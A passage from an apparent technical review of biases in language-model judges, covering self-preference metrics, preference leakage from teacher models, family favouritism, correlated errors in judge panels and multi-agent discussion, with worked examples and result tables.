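$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge picks its own answer and is wrong}}{\text{pairs where the judge's own answer is wrong}}$$

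On MATH500, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, had a legitimate share of 97.3% and a harmful rate of 86.2%. Both can be high because the legitimate share is a fraction of the pairs in which the judge picks its own answer, while the harmful rate is a fraction of the pairs in which its own answer is wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 95 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks it in 90 of those 95 and in 4 of the other 5. Its legitimate share is then 90 of 94, or 96%, and its harmful rate is 4 of 5, or 80%.

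Better generators were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three benchmarks. They preferred their own answers more often, usually when those answers were better. But on mathematics and facts, they also tended to have higher harmful rates. The rate can vary widely by task: for Llama 3.3 70B, it was 34.3% on mathematics and 73.4% on facts.

The 86.2% figure is an unweighted average across seven opponents. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Weak opponents seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so the 100% figures probably rest on very few cases.

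### Comparing a judge with a panel

Open-ended requests have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three other models instead: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their gold-judgment score, or DBG score, is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the panel gives them. If $\delta$ is how much better the judge's answer is than its opponent's, and $b$ is the judge's lean towards itself, the score is the average over all instructions of

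$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta).$$

When two answers are nearly equal in quality ($\delta = 0.5$), a lean of 0.4 raises the judge's probability of picking its own answer from 62% to 71%. When its own answer is far better ($\delta = 3$), the same lean raises it only from 95% to 97%. A judge's score therefore depends on its opponent as well as on its bias.

By the panel's standard, Qwen2.5-72B slightly undervalued its own answers. It gave them a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the panel gave them 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so comparing the two models' judgements alone would suggest that Qwen favoured itself by 2.3 points. The panel also makes mistakes. It agreed with people on 74% of 100 human-labelled pairs, but its errors partly cancelled, and its overall win rate (66%) was close to the human one (63%).

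Larger models had lower DBG scores, which seems to contradict the finding that larger models have higher harmful rates. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had a score of 2.1. But a very small model can get a high score without favouring itself. If it picks winners at random, it gives its own answers a win rate of 50%, and if the panel gives them 10%, the DBG score is 40 points.

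### Replacing the judge's answer with another bad one

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the harmful rate has a similar problem. A judge that answered a question incorrectly may be unable to recognise the right answer, so it may prefer a wrong answer even when another model wrote it.

They first split a judge's overall bias into two parts. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, $h$ the probability that it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and $l$ the probability that it picks its own when that answer is better. The bias is the rate at which the judge picks itself minus the rate at which it should:

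$$\text{bias} = \underbrace{(1-a)\,h}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{a\,(1-l)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Suppose a judge's own answer is better than the alternative in 70% of comparisons, and the judge picks its own answer 90% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is worse. The judge then wrongly picks its own answer in 15% of all comparisons (0.3 × 0.5) and wrongly rejects it in 7% (0.7 × 0.1). The bias is the difference, 8 percentage points, so the judge picks its own answer in 78% of comparisons instead of 70%.

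The control tests how much of the unearned credit has to do with the judge's own text. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, Roytburg and colleagues looked for other models whose answers had also lost to it. They put such an answer in place of the judge's own and repeated the comparison. The judge faced the same question and the same better answer, but had no answer of its own to favour. The remaining self-preference is

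$$\text{excess} = P(\text{judge picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge picks the substitute}).$$

If the judge in the example picks the substitute 45% of the time, the excess is 5 percentage points. Of the 0.15 of unearned credit, the judge would have given 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 to another model's bad answer as well, so only 0.015 is specific to its own answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, including those of both Chen teams and the summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, evaluator uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows some of these results.

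| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over the substitute, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, facts | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, facts | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, open-ended requests | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

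The first column averages token probabilities instead of counting verdicts, which is one reason it shows 54.1% for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics and not 86.2%. The model's excess of 20 points on mathematics is based on only 20 examples, but its result on facts is similar and is based on 50.

Qwen2.5-0.5B picked its own worse answers about half the time, and the substitutes about as often, as if choosing at random. Its high DBG score therefore mostly reflected poor judgement. Qwen2.5-32B picked its own worse answers less than half as often as the smaller model did, but more than half of that rate was specific to its own text. Without the control, a developer choosing a judge would have wrongly suspected the smaller model of stronger self-preference.

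The 89.6% figure is an average of reductions ranging from 47% to 167%. A reduction above 100% means the judge picked the substitute more often than its own answer. Counting every such case as exactly 100% would lower the average to about 85%, so the conclusion does not depend on these cases.

The control works best when both answers are simply wrong. It is less reliable for summaries, because two summaries can lose to the same opponent even though one is much better than the other. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better, which could explain why GPT-4 seemed to favour other models' summaries so strongly. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their substitutes had similar win rates overall, but their answers to individual questions may still have differed in quality.

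A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it still judges the conclusion correct. It would then reject a substitute that reached a different wrong conclusion, even if authorship did not matter. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes whose final answer matched the judge's. With this restriction, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B, averaged over mathematics, facts and code, fell from 12.8 points to 7.9. Some of its self-preference may therefore have been agreement with its own conclusions. The rest could come from self-recognition or a preference for familiar text, and this control does not separate the two.

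### Equal answers from 20 models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models. The researchers counted a choice only if the model picked its own answer in both presentation orders. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same model picked a designated answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference, at 30.7 points, because it picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest,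 at −22.9 points, with rates of 19.3% and 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no clear preference.

Seven of the 20 models were poor judges. They picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs where the quality scores were at least 2.5 points apart, and four of the seven were close to guessing. Of the other 13 models, six favoured themselves, five favoured others and two were close to neutral, so poor judging alone does not explain the split.

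The quality scores are a larger source of doubt. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three people who grouped cases chosen to be difficult by quality agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs. Many pairs it called equal were therefore probably unequal.

Yang, Hu and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but it cannot fully do this. Each answer in a baseline pair takes a turn as the designated one, so a judge that prefers long answers picks the designated answer once and rejects it once, and the preference cancels out. In the judge's own pairs, it does not cancel out if the judge's answers are usually longer or shorter than the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore score far below zero if it tends to write in one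 style and prefer another.

### Medical answers ranked by eight models

The largest test on recent models found self-preference in every judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used an existing set of 620 questions from practising doctors. Eight models answered them, and the same eight models ranked all the answers to each question, without names and in random order. The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares ranks for the same answer:

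$$\text{Answer Rank Bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the model that wrote it}$$

Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means the model placed its own answer higher than the others did. The average was +1.22 positions. The first two columns of the table are calculated from the judges' win rates and the models' average ranks, and the last column also corrects for the order of presentation.

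| Judge | Average rank of its answers, by itself | Average rank of its answers, by others | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

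Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges shared most of this preference. They placed its answers second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded one position. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above only 89.5% of competing ones but had three times the bias, because the other judges ranked its answers much lower.

Ansari and colleagues also compared the marks that judges gave on five criteria, which sometimes suggested the opposite of the rankings. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A strict judge can give its own answers low marks and other answers even lower ones, so ranks measure preference better here.

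Removing the criteria from the prompt left the bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the models' names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on 200 questions. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, and did not clearly depend on conversation length.

Poor judgement could explain the results for the two Qwen models. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges placed the Qwen models' answers near the bottom, so random errors by a Qwen judge would tend to move its own answers up. Random errors cannot explain the results for the other six models. The other judges placed those models' answers at 4.7 or better, so ranking at random would move them up by at most about 0.2 positions, and would move several of them down.

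It is harder to establish whether the remaining six judges were wrong. A model might use the same idea of good medical advice to write its answers and to rank them, and its rankings would then differ from the other judges' even if its idea was the best one. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' ratings, so the study shows that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not how often this leads them to prefer worse advice.

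### Human votes as the standard

Mikhailov and colleagues had human votes for every pair of answers in PRIMEAPE, their seven-language test of model judges. They measured how much more often a judge favoured an answer from its own model or model family than people and unrelated judges did. Nine of the 12 judge-generator combinations showed self-preference, ranging from 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points.

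Several of these combinations pair a judge with another model from the same family, such as GPT-5 with an older GPT-4. Among models judging their own answers, GPT-4o mini favoured its own by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2. Averaged over all the combinations, the preference was strongest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) and weakest for safety (1.7), where people declared a tie in nearly every comparison.

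### Why the results conflict

The tests differ in their standard of quality and in what they treat as a neutral judge.

| Test | Standard of quality | A neutral judge |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute answers | Answer key or a panel of models | Picks its own worse answer as often as another model's |
| Equal-quality pairs | Scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Picks its own answer as often as a typical answer of equal quality |
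| Medical rankings | The other seven judges | Ranks its own answers where the others do |
| PRIMEAPE | Human votes and unrelated judges | Picks its own answer as often as people and those judges do |

The same judge can therefore favour itself by one measure and others by another. Suppose seven other judges rank a model's answer sixth and a rival's seventh, while the model ranks its own answer fifth and the rival's fourth. Its Answer Rank Bias is +1, because it ranked its own answer one place higher than the others did. But it ranked the rival's answer three places higher than they did, and in a direct comparison it would pick the rival's. If outside graders consider the two answers equal, the equal-quality test counts this as a preference against the model's own answer.

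Self-preference also depends on the task. The results for Llama 3.3 70B, which took part in three of the tests, vary too much to summarise in a single figure. Its excess over the substitute was 23.3 points on facts and −3.8 on mathematics. Its self-preference was −15.1 points in the equal-quality test and −3.2 in PRIMEAPE.

The substitute test also used older models, mostly open ones from 2024, while the medical study used 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. No study has applied the substitute test to the medical rankings, for example by checking whether GPT-5.6 Sol also gives a higher rank to other models' answers that most judges place fifth. The substitute test gives the clearest evidence that authorship matters, at least on questions with an answer key. The evidence of self-preference in current models is broader, but it relies on other models' judgments of quality.

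### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues then tested step-by-step reasoning with substitute answers. The table gives both sets of results for MATH500.

| Judge | Harmful rate, direct verdict | Harmful rate, step by step | Excess, direct verdict (points) | Excess, step by step (points) |
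|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | −4.7 | −7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | −3.8 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | +9.4 | +18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | −2.8 | +18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | +12.4 | +8.3 |

The harmful rate fell for all five judges, but the excess rose for three of them. Working through a problem again can lower the harmful rate by helping a judge find the right answer and reject wrong ones from any author. It can also raise the excess if the judge rejects other models' mistakes more readily than its own, which may happen because its second attempt can repeat the reasoning of the first.

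Roytburg and colleagues describe the benefit of reasoning as inconsistent, but across all three benchmarks the excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 cases, including all five on facts. The comparison is rough because the two conditions cover different numbers of examples. For example, Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics had 29 examples with direct verdicts and 148 with reasoning.

Results for models trained to reason at length are also mixed. In the experiment by Chen, Wei and colleagues, versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest harmful rates on MATH500, between 15% and 35%. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested one of the same models on open-ended requests and found a DBG score of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scored only 0.6, but the panel already gave its answers a win rate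 of 92.4%, which left little room for a higher score.

Reasoning may help less with open-ended requests because there is less to work out. Yang, Hu and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning on four models with strong self-preference and found that it sometimes increased the bias slightly. They also report very strong self-preference on some tasks for the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking, but those figures are too high to be consistent with its overall score of 12.4 points.

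A judge can also argue clearly for a bad verdict, so its written justification is little help in detecting mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people only the judges' justifications and asked which answer each one favoured. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, they said the justification favoured the judge's choice in 87% of cases and the human choice in 2%.

Breaking the verdict into smaller choices worked better for the four models that Yang, Hu and colleagues tested. Each judge picked the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these choices decided its verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, the largest reduction. The judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before, but the method takes more computation than asking for a single letter.

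## Judges that share a family with the models they score

To avoid self-preference, an evaluator can choose a judge that wrote none of the answers, but the judge may still be related to a model that wrote one. Developers train many small models on text from larger ones, and a company's models often share training data. A judge tends to favour related models, most strongly those trained on its own output. Even unrelated models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of judges offers less protection than its size suggests.

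### Preference leakage

Developers often train a model, the student, on answers from a stronger model, the teacher. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a student because the judge is the student's teacher or is related to it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines three ways in which teacher and judge can be related. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, meaning that developers made one by training the other further or by training a new model on the other's output. Or they can belong to the same family, such as GPT or Gemini, whose members usually share a design and much of their training data.

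In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B, the student, on each teacher's answers and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They started from base models because a model already trained as an assistant might have learned from another model's output. The teachers then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

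Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of teacher $i$, and $A(i,j)$ the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. The leakage score for two teachers is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right).$$

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%.

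When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to $d/(4A(1-A))$, where $d$ is the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student and $A$ is their average. For evenly matched students, the score equals the gap between the judges, which was 18.3 points here. The score does not show which judge is biased, because it would be the same if GPT-4o were neutral and Gemini caused the whole gap.

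The next table averages the scores over both benchmarks. It includes a later test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher.

| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
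| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A score near zero means the two judges agreed about the students, which could mean that both were neutral or that both favoured the same student. Three people compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions to provide an outside standard. Relative to their votes, Gemini was the most biased towards its students and Llama the least.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship and the training method, using Mistral students and judges from the GPT and Gemini families.

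| Link between judge and student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge is the teacher, fine-tuning on its answers | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher and judge from the same series | 8.9% |
| Teacher and judge from different series of one family | 2.8% |
| Judge is the teacher, preference training on its verdicts | 5.2% |
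| Judge is the teacher, four of its answers in the prompt | −2.7% |

In the two inheritance tests, the judge favoured a new Mistral student almost as strongly when the student's training data came from another Mistral model that had learned from the judge. The 2.8% score for different series is harder to interpret because the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Judges that are worse at telling answers apart give win rates closer to 50%, which also lowers the score.

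In the preference-training test, the teachers judged pairs of answers but did not write them, so the student had less of their style to copy. This may explain the much lower score. When the researchers mixed a teacher's answers with other data, leakage grew with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold. Leakage was weakest on mathematics questions and stronger on writing and programming.

### Why leakage is hard to detect

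An evaluator checking for self-preference knows which answers the judge wrote and can exclude them or test the judge with substitutes. To detect preference leakage, the evaluator needs to know what data the student model learned from, which most developers do not disclose. Undisclosed links between models may be common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

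When Li and colleagues asked the three teachers to identify their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. But a small text classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students' writing therefore contained signs of the teacher that the judges could not identify, but that may have influenced their scores. This is evidence against the idea that judges favour their own text because they recognise it, unless leakage and self-preference have different causes.

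Style and formatting are part of the trace. After another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting had a similar effect. The score for Llama and Gemini fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that small student models also adopted their teachers' value preferences after fine-tuning on ordinary task answers that contained no explicit opinions about demographic groups.

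Li and colleagues tried several corrections on human-labelled comparisons involving students of GPT-4. They measured the difference between the judge's error rates in the two directions, which was 17.8 points before correction. Warning the judge against self-preference did not reduce it (18.3 points). Estimating the bias on similar comparisons and subtracting it reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but the estimate requires a separate set of examples.

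The evidence from public leaderboards is thin. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Three models are too few to attribute such a small difference to leakage.

### Favouring the same family

Judges can favour a relative even when no known teacher connects them. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured this with human scores as the standard of quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers on six criteria, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained annotators scored the same answers. The researchers fitted a linear regression to the score that judge $j$ gave to an answer:

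$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

Here $S$ is the average human score, $\delta_j$ is how lenient the judge is, and $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge's scores follow human opinion. Each bracket equals 1 when the description inside it applies and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ measures self-preference and $\lambda_F$ measures the bonus for other models in the judge's family $F$. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the criterion and random error. If a judge has a $\lambda_F$ of 0.02 and gives 0.92 to an answer from an unrelated model, it would on average give 0.94 to an answer from another model in its family with the same human score.

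GPT and Claude judges gave models from their own family higher scores than the human ratings justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but most scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so a difference of 0.02 could change a ranking. Controlling for length or replacing the human scores with those of unrelated models did not change the pattern. However, the regression has no term for the model that wrote the answer, so if the human scores miss some of the quality of GPT answers, the missing part can look like family bias.

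*Who Judges Matters* compares the support that different judges give to the same family's answers. Four open model families each judged every pairing of the four, and no judge scored its own text. Qwen's judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a lift of 7.6 points. The lifts were 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing the support each judge gave its own family with the support it gave the others would have misleadingly made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

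Predictability may account for much of this bias. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token in answers from models in their own family as in answers from other models. Controlling for this difference in a regression reduced the family effect by 61%, although the analysis does not show that predictability causes the bias.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that judges favour models from their own family even on requirements that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, a study of 12 models that caption images, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that some related models favoured each other, perhaps because their developers had reused components and training data. The evidence for the newest models is weaker. Ansari and colleagues found that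 judges ranked medical answers from their own family higher than judges from other families did, but the same-family figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge can also overrate another model because both believe the same false things. To measure this, researchers have to allow for accuracy, since two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. If two models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and make independent errors, the expected share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is

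$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

This is 82% for two models with 90% accuracy and 50% for two with 50%. Error consistency, an earlier measure, compares the observed share $c_{\text{obs}}$ with this baseline:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If the two models with 90% accuracy match on 91% of questions, then $k$ = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap.

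Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure for multiple-choice questions and called their version CAPA. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and defines observed agreement as the probability that the models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The chance baseline includes matching wrong answers, so two models that each put an average probability of 0.5 on the correct one of ten options would agree by chance 0.25 + 0.25/9 ≈ 28% of the time. If their observed agreement is 50%, CAPA is (0.50 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or about 0.31.

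Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-form answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. The models had also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which provided their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects the models' accuracy, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

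A judge can overrate models from its own family even without a bias towards similar models, because it will mark a wrong answer correct if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, and underrated more accurate ones because it penalised right answers to questions that it got wrong.

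Shared mistakes become more common as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. Kim and colleagues found the same trend among 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, even after accounting for which company made each model. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Neither study establishes why stronger models make similar mistakes.

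### What a panel of judges adds

A common remedy for a biased judge is to take a majority vote among several. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. Suppose instead that the three act as one judge in 56% of cases and judge independently in the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.56, and the majority is right with probability 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.896 = 84.2%.

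| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| All three agree | 52.0% | 78.9% |
| Verdict is right when all three agree | 98.5% | 85.4% |

Shared errors remove more than half of the gain over a single judge. They also make unanimity more common and less informative.

The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. They convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$,

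$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

With an average correlation of 0.56, three judges count as 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above $1/\bar\rho$ if the average correlation $\bar\rho$ stays the same. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it does not directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) examined 21 combinations of model and prompt for checking product data.

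| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok, Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each, Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Seven families, Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product data, *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Judges chosen from different companies still tend to make the same errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, it was about the same between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the test data, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label and be marked as making the same error.

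A panel can be less accurate than its best member. In Kohli's three tests, the panel was 0.2 points more accurate than the best judge in one and 2.5 and 6.5 points less accurate in the other two. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for answering questions, where a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. The panel in *SynthAVE* did outperform every individual judge. An evaluator without labelled examples may not know which judge is best, so a panel can still be the safer choice.

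Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent but still leave it less accurate than a smaller panel of strong judges. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

Panels work better against biases that differ between judges than against biases they share. If each judge favours its own family, a mixed panel can outvote each of them. In the rubric study, a majority vote of five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. But if most judges prefer long answers, the panel will too. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust each judge's ratings towards the group's consensus. This raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81,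 but they warn that it could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

### Judges that discuss a case before ruling

Judges can also exchange arguments before reaching a verdict. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge score two answers and a critic respond with objections and its own scores. The judge could then revise its scores, and the exchange could run for up to three rounds. Unlike a debater in debate-based oversight, the critic challenges the judge's verdict rather than defending an assigned answer.

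The table shows how often the final verdict on MT-Bench stayed the same after a change to the prompt, such as swapping the answers, lengthening one of them or adding a claim that most people preferred one. DeepSeek-V3 played both roles in these results.

| Change to the prompt | No discussion | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| One answer lengthened | 74.6% | 68.7% | 70.4% |
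| Claimed majority opinion | 74.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Judge told to reason first | 88.3% | 75.8% | 71.7% |

Consistency fell after the first round for every combination of judge and critic, and further rounds did not restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias. But more random verdicts are also less consistent, and the critic's prompt encouraged it to disagree with the judge. Separating bias from randomness would require repeating each discussion without changing the prompt, as Shi and colleagues did for single judges.

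When GPT-4o mini discussed MT-Bench answers with a copy of itself as critic, the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the answers switched order fell from 79.3% to 64.8% over three rounds. With a critic modified to have no position bias, that share rose to 83.1%.

Ma and colleagues also tested a meta-judge, a model that reads several independent verdicts and either selects one or writes its own. Its overall consistency was usually within two points of a single judge's. Larger pools of verdicts made it more resistant to position bias. With GPT-4o mini as the meta-judge on a second dataset, consistency after swapping the order of the answers rose from 79.3% when the model judged alone to 85.4% when it was given four verdicts. Adding the unbiased critic's verdict to the pool made little difference, and the meta-judge did not select it more often than the others.

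## Training a model on another model's verdicts, or on its own

A biased judge does more harm in training than on a leaderboard. If a judge favours long answers, a leaderboard that uses it will rank some models too high. A generator trained on its verdicts will learn to write longer answers. The change in the generator can be much larger than the judge's bias, because the odds of a favoured answer grow exponentially with its reward. Whether the bias keeps growing over repeated rounds of training seems to depend mainly on whether each round starts from the model the previous round produced.

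### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harmful answers. Instead, they had models apply 16 short written principles, such as choosing what a wise, ethical and polite person would say.

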